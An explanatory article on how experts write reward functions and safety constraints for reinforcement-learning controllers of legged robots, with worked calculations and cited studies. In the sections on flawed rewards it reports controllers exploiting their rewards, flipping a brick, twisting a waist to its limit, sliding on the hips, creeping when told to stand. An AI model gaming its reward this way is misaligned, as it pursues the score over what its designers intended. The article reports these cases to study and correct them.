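# Expert-written rewards and goal states as a bottleneck for safe robots with many behaviours

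## How does one robot controller hold many behaviours?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's software to make high-scoring actions more likely. Roboticists often use this method for legged robots, whose motion over mud, stairs or gravel is hard to capture in equations. The resulting controller typically does one thing, but a useful robot has to do several. An inspection robot, for example, might walk to a site, crouch under a pipe and stand still while its camera records. Experts have usually written the formulas that distinguish such behaviours. Whether that work limits how many behaviours a robot can safely learn is an open question.

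### The vocabulary, on one robot

A four-legged robot such as the Unitree Go1, a commercial machine with twelve motorised joints, may have to walk, crouch and stand still. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained a single controller for the Go1 that covers walking, crouching, hopping and more.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including joint angles and speeds, the tilt and height of the body, and how slippery the floor is. The robot senses only part of this. Encoders on the Go1 measure joint angles and speeds, and an accelerometer gives the direction of gravity, but no sensor measures friction. Margolis and Agrawal therefore give the controller its last 30 readings, and a small network uses them to estimate friction and body speed.

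An *action* is what the controller sends out. On the Go1 it is a set of twelve target joint angles, 50 times a second. A simple feedback loop turns each target into motor torque, in the form that Yuan and Li (2022), in *Multi-expert synthesis for versatile locomotion and manipulation skills*, write out:

torque = K_P × (target angle − measured angle) − K_D × joint speed

The joint behaves like a damped spring, and the action moves the point the spring pulls towards. The *policy*, or controller, maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and roboticists write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.

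A *reward function* scores each moment of activity, usually as a weighted sum of terms. For walking, Margolis and Agrawal use a term that peaks when the body's speed equals the requested speed and decays towards zero as the two diverge. For crouching, a penalty grows with the square of the gap between actual and requested body height. The *return* adds up the rewards over time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

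Here γ, the *discount*, is a number just below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. In *SHOES* (2026), a method for adapting legged robots to changed hardware, γ is 0.99. If a robot acts 50 times a second, a reward one second away then has a weight of about 0.61, and a reward ten seconds away has a weight of less than 0.01. A fall therefore counts heavily against the steps just before it and hardly at all against a choice made half a minute earlier. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This is an average over many runs, because pushes, sensor noise and the policy's own randomness make every run different.

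### The selecting input

Our three behaviours conflict. When the robot stands upright on flat ground, it might need to set off, fold its legs or stay put, and a policy that receives only the state cannot tell which. So engineers add an input, x, to specify the behaviour, and train the policy π(a | s, x). *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a contextual Markov decision process, in which the reward, R(s, a, x), depends on the same input.

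The simplest kind of x is a behaviour label. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, give a humanoid's policy a row of zeros with a single one, whose position marks standing, walking, running or a transition. In *MUJICA* (2026), a controller for robots with wheels on their legs, a second network picks the label from recent sensor readings, so a person doesn't have to set it by hand.

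A command is a number on a scale, such as a target speed. Margolis and Agrawal use three numbers for motion (forward, sideways, turning) and eight more for style, among them stepping frequency, stance width and body height. Crouching is therefore a low body-height command and needs no label of its own. Body height ranges from 10 to 45 centimetres in training, and an operator lowered it to take the real robot under a bar 22 centimetres off the ground. One network can produce a wide range of behaviours from such commands. The policy in *Around the World* (2026) follows speed and posture commands to take a 270-gram quadruped through walking, flight and landing, with no separate logic to switch between them. In *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), one policy follows speed commands in five gaits, with typical errors in forward speed of 0.07 to 0.15 metres per second.

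A goal state is a target configuration of the robot or its surroundings, such as a low body with folded legs and the feet in set positions. Gigliotti and colleagues treat it as the special case in which x is itself a state. It suits crouching better than walking, which has no final pose. It also doesn't specify how the robot should get there. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must carry a book to a sofa and keep out of part of the room on the way. The goal state expresses only the first requirement.

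The remaining kind is a learned skill code, usually written z. It is an arbitrary vector that training links to a distinguishable behaviour, without anyone naming the behaviour first. Margolis and Agrawal considered this approach but rejected it because the resulting behaviours might not be useful and a person could not tune them.

### How the input gets its meaning

These inputs mean nothing at the start of training. *The Role of Modularity and Neuro-Regulation for the Production of Multiple Behaviors* (Massagué Respall, 2020) describes a simulated one-legged hopper that had to jump either forward or straight up. Two extra inputs were set to 5 and 0 for forward jumps and to 0 and 5 for upward jumps. The controller learned to link each pair of values to a behaviour through two hand-written rewards. The forward reward was based on progress towards a target. The upward reward was twice the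 rate of change in height, minus half the forward reward. The factor of two kept the rewards for the two behaviours about equal, and the subtraction made the behaviours more distinct.

Even so, the first attempts produced only one behaviour. The evolutionary training method scored variants of the network and moved towards the better ones. According to Massagué Respall, variants whose label made high scores easier tended to win, whatever their ability. Comparing only variants with the same label helped, giving an average score of 1,382, compared with 1,137 for testing each variant on both behaviours in turn. So even for a toy robot with three joints, the expert supplied two formulas, a balance between them and a fair way of comparing candidates.

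For comparison, Margolis and Agrawal trained a second policy by the same method but removed every reward term tied to the eight style inputs. Its actions did not depend on those inputs. It kept the robot at one body height, and the robot could not pass under the bar.

A single number chosen by a person can separate two behaviours in the reward. *SHOES* separates standing still from walking slowly at a commanded motion of 0.1. Below that threshold, the reward tolerates much less deviation from the standing posture (a third as much at the hip), and the terms for gait and foot clearance also switch. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses different targets and reward shapes for a moving and a stationary robot.

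Peng and colleagues tag each reward term as shared or specific to a gait, and a mask switches off the terms that don't apply. For example, the robot is rewarded for pushing off when it runs and for staying still when it stands. They also introduce the gaits in stages, because training them all at once often made the rewards conflict. With the resulting policy, the simulated robot stands, walks, runs and changes gait. On the physical robot, they showed standing, walking and the change from walking to standing, but not running.

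Whoever writes the reward R(s, a, x) decides what the label x means. If the formula for "crouch" leaves out the knees, the robot may learn to kneel when given the label "crouch".

### What "safe" has to cover

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five definitions of safety, from never entering a state that people have marked unsafe to always being able to return to an earlier state. They also call for the safety of the robot, its environment and the people nearby. For a walking robot, this means no falls, no damage to the machine and no harmful contact with people or objects. A robot with many behaviours must stay within these limits during every behaviour and while switching between them.

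In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), one or two dynamic falls cracked an unprotected humanoid's housings, damaged its circuit boards and jammed its motors. With soft protectors, it went through more than thirty falls. *SafeFall* (2025) addresses fall damage in software, using a separate policy that takes over once a fall is unavoidable. Regulation is still at an early stage, with a committee draft from the standards body ISO, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including quadrupeds, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. According to the draft's scope, such robots can become unstable without power, so cutting the power is not a reliable way to make one safe.

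A robot can perform each behaviour reliably and still fail when switching between them. Some engineers train a separate policy for each behaviour, an approach Gigliotti and colleagues favour because each policy can be small, quick to train and tested alone. But the outgoing policy may leave the robot in a position from which the incoming one cannot recover, so most systems stop the robot before switching. A single network can also fail at transitions. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a policy trained on flat walking and isolated obstacle skills completed 0% of obstacle runs, and adding practice at the transitions raised that to 98%. Those figures measure completed runs, not injuries or breakages.

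A *safety constraint* is a limit on harm that stands apart from the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form. A cost function c scores each moment for harm, say 1 when a thigh strikes the ground and 0 otherwise. Training then seeks the highest expected return among policies that satisfy

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

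where E is the average over runs and d is a limit that somebody sets. Compare the usual alternative. Margolis and Agrawal put thigh and calf collisions into the reward as a penalty with weight −0.02, so a policy can in principle accept some collisions if they buy enough speed. Under a constraint, no amount of speed makes up for going over the limit.

The limit can have a physical meaning. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven legged robots this way in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They convert a tolerated probability D into the limit d = D / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If body contact is tolerated in 1% of time steps and γ is 0.99, then d = 1.

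A policy can keep an average within its limit and still have a rare, very bad fall. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish a stricter kind of constraint that must hold at every step. It is harder to learn under, but it suits motor torque, where a single excess can ruin the hardware. Averages also hide differences between behaviours. Suppose the robot walks 90% of the time without touching anything and crouches 10% of the time, with contact in 9% of its crouching steps. Overall contact is 0.9%, which is within a 1% limit, but contact during the crouch is nine times that limit. A multi-behaviour controller therefore has to meet the bound for each x separately, and during changes from one x to another.

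### Training in simulation

Nearly all of this trial and error happens in a physics simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues explain why in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time and at a fraction of the cost, and falls don't damage any hardware.

A physical robot differs from its simulated version in ways that affect how well a policy works. Simulators reduce a foot's contact with the ground to a few points and a simple friction rule. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the available torque. Real motors lag, gears wear, and sensor noise is messier than the random numbers used to simulate it. A policy can also score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone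 nearby.

Engineers reduce the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real robot and varying the simulated one. Margolis and Agrawal built the Go1's delay of about 20 milliseconds into the simulator and varied the payload from −1 to 3 kilograms, motor strength from 90% to 110%, and floor friction from 0.4 to 1.0 during training. They report that gaits learned from the speed-tracking term alone had not, as of 2022, been shown to work on real robots. This makes more work for reward designers, who add terms for smoothness, foot clearance, energy use or the timing of steps. A good part of a typical reward function therefore compensates for the simulator's shortcomings.

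The gap between simulation and reality affects constraints too. A policy that stays within a limit in simulation may exceed it on the real robot, and the robot may lack the sensors to check some limits, such as one on the exact force of a collision.

### The bottleneck claim

The claim that expert specification holds back safe robots with many behaviours has three parts, which could turn out differently.

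Adding a behaviour to a working controller takes substantial expert time, because someone has to write reward terms, tune their weights and inspect training runs. Kim and colleagues say that designers often use ten or more reward terms and that tuning them often takes several months. This is a practitioners' estimate with no time log behind it, but other papers describe a similar burden. Margolis and Agrawal call the tuning tedious and say it must be repeated for each new task, and *WARL* (2026) says new tasks take a lot of design effort because they rely on task-specific rewards and training environments. However, in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), adding one term for body pitch was enough to make a quadruped walk on two legs, in eleven patterns of leg coordination. Earlier handstands had typically needed heavy tuning or expert recordings.

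Another part of the bottleneck is fragility, which would mean that a working specification fails after modest changes to the robot, the terrain or the weights, or yields high return without the intended behaviour. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the ordinary causes: a wrong sign, bad scaling and a missing failure condition. The test for fragility is to change one thing and see whether an expert has to step in.

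The last claim is that total effort should rise at least in proportion to the number of behaviours N. It should rise faster if behaviours interfere with each other or if each switch between them needs attention, because there are N(N − 1) ordered switches, which is 6 for three behaviours and 90 for ten. A fair count of behaviours is based on what the robot can recognisably do, not on the number of reward terms. One term with an adjustable body height can produce many crouches, and counting terms would make growth proportional by definition. The claim fails if someone can add a tenth behaviour for a small fraction of the work the first one took, on a real robot, with the safety limits still holding in all ten behaviours and in the switches between them.

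## What does an expert write when designing a reward?

A reward for walking is a list of formulas, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) lists all nine formulas used for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed and turning commands over slopes, stairs and obstacles.

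| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1 |
| Turning speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed of the body | −speed² | 4 |
| Roll and pitch rates | −rate² | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | −(acceleration² + speed²) | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | −torque² | 0.00002 |
| Change in target joint angles | −rate of change² | 0.25 |
| Collisions | −number of collisions | 0.001 |
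| Foot air time | seconds in the air − 0.5, added over the feet | 2 |

The error is the difference between the commanded and actual values. Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the time step, 0.02 seconds, which leaves the relative weights of the terms unchanged.

### What each group of terms does

Only the two tracking terms describe the task, and the 0.25 in them sets how quickly the reward falls as the tracking error grows. A robot that misses its target speed by 0.2 metres per second still earns 85% of the maximum.

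The penalties on vertical speed and on roll and pitch rates keep the body steady. Bobbing up and down at 0.3 metres per second incurs a penalty of 0.36, more than a third of the reward for perfect speed tracking. The torque penalty discourages effort, and the penalties on joint motion and on changing targets make the movement smoother. The weights look very unequal because the quantities they multiply differ so much in size. If each of the twelve joints applies 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800, and the weight of 0.00002 turns that into a penalty of 0.096.

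A knee or shank that touches something counts as a collision, as does a foot that hits a vertical surface. Each collision subtracts 0.001 from the reward, about a hundredth of that torque penalty, so this term alone can hardly keep the legs off the stairs. Contact with the robot's main body ends the attempt, and the robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. This stopping rule, which isn't in the table, is therefore the design's strongest protection against falls.

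The air-time term rewards longer steps, which Rudin and colleagues wanted because they look better. No term in the list covers body height or the order in which the legs move. The robot always settled into a trot, but it often dragged a leg or carried its body unreasonably high or low. Rudin and colleagues eliminated these problems by retuning the weights.

### Longer lists for humanoids

Rewards for humanoids often have 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). The reward for the Duke Humanoid V2, a robot with movable cameras, has 21 terms (*Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design*, 2026). Five reward the robot for following commands for its body, arms and cameras. Three encourage it to keep its torso upright, its joints near a reference pose and its feet flat. Six shape the gait,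 with penalties for slipping and hard landings. The other seven cover effort, smoothness, joint limits and collisions between the robot's own parts.

Many of these terms contain further numbers that someone has to choose. The torque penalty starts only above half of each joint's limit, and the landing penalty only above a set impact speed. Each tracking formula has its own tolerance, and the weight on arm movement rises from 0.01 to 0.5. *SSR* (2026), a humanoid controller for rough ground, adds a second set of weights: 1.0 for the locomotion terms as a group, 0.25 for footholds and 0.2 for style.

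A short list of reward terms can be enough. Seo and colleagues trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with fewer than ten terms, adding one only when the robot needed it. They included terms for speed tracking, foot height, a default pose, foot alignment, an upright torso and smooth actions, plus a small reward for every step without a fall. They taught the robots to stand without adding a reward term, by setting the commanded speed to zero in 20% of cases.

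Parts of these rewards also carry over from one robot to another. Five years later, *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) still uses the tracking formula with 0.25 for the Unitree H1 and G1 humanoids. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses the same tolerance but changes the weights. Speed tracking has a weight of 1.5 and turning 0.75 on three Unitree quadrupeds, while on the G1 speed tracking has a weight of 1.0 and turning 2.0.

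Rudin and colleagues tested in simulation whether a whole reward could be reused on other robots. It worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on an ANYmal with an arm. The Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, needed lower torque penalties and changes to its motor settings and default pose. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward term for standing on one foot before it would walk. An expert who wants a robot to walk can thus reuse most of an existing reward, but has less to reuse for a behaviour that has no published reward.

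### When effort outweighs the task

An illustrative calculation shows how one weight can change which behaviour wins. Suppose the command is 1.0 metre per second and the reward has only two parts: the tracking formula exp(−error²/0.25), and a penalty of w times squared effort. Walking at 0.8 metres per second earns exp(−0.16) = 0.852 for tracking. Standing still earns exp(−4) = 0.018. Let squared effort be 800 for walking and 100 for standing (both figures are invented). Walking scores higher as long as

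0.852 − 800w > 0.018 − 100w

so w has to stay below 0.834/700, or about 0.0012.

| Effort weight w | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.836 | 0.016 |
| 0.0010 | 0.052 | −0.082 |
| 0.0011 | −0.028 | −0.092 |
| 0.0015 | −0.348 | −0.132 |

Above 0.0012, a robot that must choose between the two does best to ignore the command. Both totals are already negative from about 0.00107 upwards, so if a fall ends the attempt without a penalty, the robot does best to fall over at once and score roughly zero. Designers guard against this by rewarding the robot for staying up or penalising a fall. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* gives a reward of 0.02 per step for survival, and *Bridging the Gap* puts a weight of −200 on early termination for the G1.

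Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, measured a related effect in simulation. They divided the reward into task terms and behaviour terms, which discourage jerk, effort and abrupt actions:

reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

On four robot-arm tasks, ordinary training with w = 0.25 succeeded 62.1% of the time. Training on the task terms alone until progress levelled off, then phasing in the behaviour terms, raised success to 97.6%. Both methods ended with the same reward, so the reward allowed success and ordinary training had got stuck on a poor solution. At w = 0.75, success fell to nearly 0% with both methods. Staged training helps when a robot gets stuck on the way to a good solution, but it can't help when standing still scores best, as in the calculation above.

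### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The most direct way to reward a task is to reward only success. This is called a *sparse* reward. For example, a robot that has to cross a room gets 1 on arrival and 0 at every other moment. The reward matches the goal exactly, but an untrained robot may never arrive, and if every attempt scores zero, the scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Experts therefore use *dense* rewards, which give feedback at every step, and usually find them by trial and error, as Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

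Many rewards combine the two. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), a simulated wheeled robot earned 100 points for reaching its goal, and dense terms rewarded smooth driving, a reference speed, closeness to a planned path and progress along it. A collision ended the attempt but carried no penalty, because in tests a penalty mainly discouraged exploration and didn't improve the final policy.

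Adding dense terms can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that never does. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. For a move from state s to state s′, the robot receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Over a whole run, the extras add up to

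(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. Every later potential cancels in the same way. As long as the potentials stay within bounds, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. (In a run that stops, the final state needs a potential of zero for the sum to work out.)

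Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and the potential is minus its distance from the door. Ignoring the discount, the robot gains 1 for each metre it moves towards the door and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, so walking in a circle gains nothing overall. If the designer rewards approaching but forgets to penalise retreating, the robot can collect reward for ever by pacing back and forth without going through the door. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of shaping to added rewards that were not built from potentials.

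*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows something more about the robot's world.

None of the nine terms for ANYmal is a difference of potentials. The torque term, for example, subtracts reward for effort at every step and never returns it, so a gait that uses more torque ends with a lower total than one that uses less. The expert wants this term to favour the gentler gait, which it could not do if it cancelled out. The progress term of Freitag, Ceder and colleagues is potential-based, but it only helps the robot find a goal that the other terms already reward. The theorem does not cover penalties on effort, smoothness and contact, so an expert has to train the robot to find out what they do.

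### Write, train, watch, adjust

Reward design is iterative. The expert first writes the terms, tolerances, weights and stopping rules, and chooses the commands the robot will practise. There is usually an existing reward to start from. *Fast World Planner* (2026), a planning method for the Unitree Go2 quadruped and the G1, took its Go2 reward from earlier work and its G1 reward from a simulator's standard example, then replaced the gait term. The new term switches off when the command is below 0.1, the same threshold that separates walking from standing in *SHOES*.

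The next step, training, has become very fast. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel on one graphics card and trained a policy for rough terrain in under 20 minutes. A single robot would need 34 days to take the same number of steps, about 147 million. The earlier legged controllers they list took between 12 and 120 hours to train, though on different tasks. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid policy in 15 minutes.

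Someone then has to watch the robot, because the return can rise while a leg drags if no term penalises dragging. Trials on hardware bring up other problems. The real ANYmal's map of the terrain was less accurate than the simulated one, which mattered most at high speed, so Rudin and colleagues capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second without changing the reward.

Most adjustments do go into the reward. Before its trials on a real Go2, *Fast World Planner* changed two components to get more precise tracking and better standing. One change added a narrower tracking formula to the wide one, because the narrow formula is more sensitive to small errors. As an illustration, an error of 0.2 metres per second reduces the reward by only 15% with 0.25 in the formula, but would reduce it by 63% with 0.04. The wide formula is still needed to guide the robot early in training, because the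 narrow one alone would give a motionless robot almost zero reward and hardly any more for its first slow steps.

Training restarts after each change to the reward. If a reward takes 50 rounds, the computing takes 250 days at 120 hours a round, or less than 17 hours at 20 minutes a round. With the faster training, most of the remaining time is the expert's own, which these figures don't include. The expert has to watch the robot, work out which term caused a fault and choose a new number. Faster training also helps experts indirectly. Rudin and colleagues used their many quick runs to reduce the set-up to its essentials, and Seo and colleagues found that fewer terms made tuning simpler.

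Designers may have to keep revising a reward after the robot goes into service. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe designers who write a reward for a few test scenes. When it produces the wrong behaviour in a new scene, they add that scene to the set and revise the reward. He and Dragan argue that this can go on indefinitely for a self-driving car, because the car keeps encountering situations that nobody foresaw.

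In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to driving rewards published in leading venues, wherever the papers gave enough detail. They found "near-universal flaws" and widespread design by trial and error, and they ran into obstacles when they tried to design a driving reward themselves. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), criticises driving rewards for ignoring context and for combining conflicting aims poorly. Specialists wrote the rewards that Knox and colleagues checked, and those rewards had passed peer review, though a flawed reward doesn't always lead to a crash and findings about cars may not apply to legged robots. Knox and colleagues suspect that the same flaws are common in other tasks.

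### Tools that lighten the work

Some of the difficulty comes from having to satisfy many scenes at once: a new weight fixes one and breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each scene and had a program merge them. The program treats each written reward as a clue to the true one. It assumes that

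probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true score of the resulting behaviour)

where β expresses how good a designer the person is. A candidate for the true reward becomes more plausible if the behaviours people asked for would score well under it. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible candidates.

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 online workers for a grid-world task and 60 for a robot-arm task. In the arm task, people used sliders to set four weights, for distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Writing a separate reward for each scene took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all scenes, and it reduced regret, the shortfall in true score on new scenes, by 69.8%. The time saving was clear with five scenes but not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the path the robot was supposed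 to take, which a real designer has to decide on first.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a robot with many behaviours. It assumes that all the scenes share one true reward, but walking and crouching have different ones. It could help an expert design a crouching reward that works under pipes, tables and low doors, but someone would have to repeat the process for each further behaviour.

He and Dragan address a different part of the loop, choosing what to test next. Their program keeps a range of possible true rewards and picks the scene in which the designer's next answer should narrow that range the most. Fourteen robotics experts from the authors' own institution used it over four rounds to design rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards designed using random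 scenes or scenes that looked difficult. Some of the most useful scenes contained no violation. In several of these, the car only just missed a collision, so counting crashes would not have identified them.

Choosing each scene took four minutes of computing, because the program planned the car's path for 500 possible rewards in each of 64 candidate scenes, or 32,000 plans in total. If each plan required a 20-minute training run, as for a legged robot, choosing one scene would take more than a year on one graphics card. He and Dragan acknowledge that using reinforcement learning this way is impractical and leave a more efficient version as an open problem.

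In a third approach, the expert does not set the weights. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second policy, the teacher, alongside the robot's own. The expert writes a main reward for reaching the target and several auxiliary terms, such as a reward for progress or a penalty for collisions. During training, the teacher gives each auxiliary term a weight between 0 and 1, based on the robot's recent results. The teacher's own reward is the robot's main reward.

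In simulated navigation through narrow spaces, robots trained with the automatic weights reached the target in 82.67% of runs, compared with 80.32% for fixed expert weights, a gap about as large as the spread between repeated runs. The gap was much larger in off-road driving, at 76.67% against 34.44%. A real one-tenth-scale truck crossed rocks in all five trials with the automatic weights and in two of five with the expert weights. Five trials are few, and the result depends on how good the experts' weights were, but it suggests that weights that change during training can beat fixed ones and that people may not need to tune them.

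People still choose the reward terms and define success, and those choices matter more for safety than tuning the weights. The teacher gets no reward for keeping the truck level. It raised the penalty for tilting while the truck was learning and lowered it later. In simulation, the truck pitched slightly more than under the expert weights (6.06 degrees against 5.33), but on the real truck both roll and pitch were lower. In the navigation task, the teacher can reduce the collision penalty to zero if that helps the robot reach its target. An expert who wants a firm limit on tilt or collisions has to set it where the teacher can't change it.

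## Why do expert-written rewards go wrong?

An expert's reward function can omit something that matters, reward the wrong thing, or work only with the algorithm, settings and simulator on which the expert tuned it. Fixing the first two problems means adding or changing a term. The third is harder to notice because the reward function may look fine until someone trains with it under different settings.

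### What the reward leaves out

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place. The robot gets no penalty for spilling the water on nearby electronics. A person might move the electronics aside first, but it is hard to write a reward or constraint that produces this foresight.

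*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) measures the effect of omitting a reward term on a simulated humanoid. The original reward penalised turning at the waist. Bora removed that penalty for rough ground because it came from a robot that turns at the hips. The new policy kept the waist twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. The training statistics did not show this problem. The average reward was higher than a corrected policy's (27.4 against 25.7), and the twisted robot fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). When no term covers a joint, a slight advantage in turning it one way is enough to push it to its limit. Bora's final design gives the waist a commanded angle and rewards the robot for matching it.

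A stopping rule can also be a hidden part of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, includes one about a simulated humanoid. The standard task ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The researchers removed this rule because they wanted to collect as many gaits as possible. The robot then fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule saves computing time, but it had also ruled out every gait of this kind.

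### What the reward pays for by mistake

In a well-known early case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). The arm learned nothing from a reward for success alone, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. In one version, the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned it by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. After they fixed the rewards, the arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

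Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. To make it roll, the designers rewarded angular velocity. The robot rocked in place when that term dominated and hopped like a frog when the heading term did. Changing the reward alone never produced proper rolling, which came only after the designers locked the outer joints at 90 degrees.

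Bora's humanoid crept forward when told to stand still because its tracking reward used the formula that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal, exp(−error²/0.25), which is almost flat near zero error. If creeping made balance easier and so added 0.4 times the robot's speed to its reward (an invented figure), creeping at 0.05 metres per second would gain 0.02 and lose only 0.01 in tracking, so the total reward would rise. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed whenever the command is zero. At the same speed the penalty is 0.075, which outweighs the gain. Measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. These results come from one training run in simulation, but the flaw follows from the shape of the formula and could affect any robot that uses it.

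A correct term with the wrong weight can be just as harmful, especially for safety. According to *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot learns unsafe behaviour if its collision penalty is too small and avoids all contact if the penalty is too large. In a simulated button-pressing task with a greatly increased penalty, policies trained with an existing method never touched the button. Policies given a different kind of initial training still solved the task, so the failure depended on the training method as well as the weight.

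### Rewards that fit only one training set-up

Booth and colleagues studied this dependence in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulation in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step and lasts until the agent drinks. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

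A reward in this world is four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that clearly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They then changed one setting, trained again, and compared the two rankings of the rewards by true score.

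Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.07 means that two rewards rank a pair of items in the same order 53.5% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
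| Discount, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46% to 56.5% |

A reward that works well with one training setting can work poorly with another. One such setting is the discount, which determines how much an agent values future rewards. With one reward, agents were well fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps over all of training when the discount was 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99.

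The discount results need careful interpretation because changing the discount also changes the task somewhat. The discount is part of what the agent maximises, and at 0.5 a meal ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of a meal now. The true score also covers all of training, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour slowly ranks low. But changing the learning rate does not change the task, and agreement was still only 0.11. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) also found complex dependencies between the reward and the algorithm's settings in a simulated lunar lander, so the effect is not limited to gridworlds.

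### How experts design rewards

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, including 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates, design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten.

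Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent that maximised it perfectly would not get the best true score in every layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners. In that case 83% of all submissions were valid, compared with 47% when the two were as far apart as possible. All the available algorithms could have learned from the true score itself, yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties.

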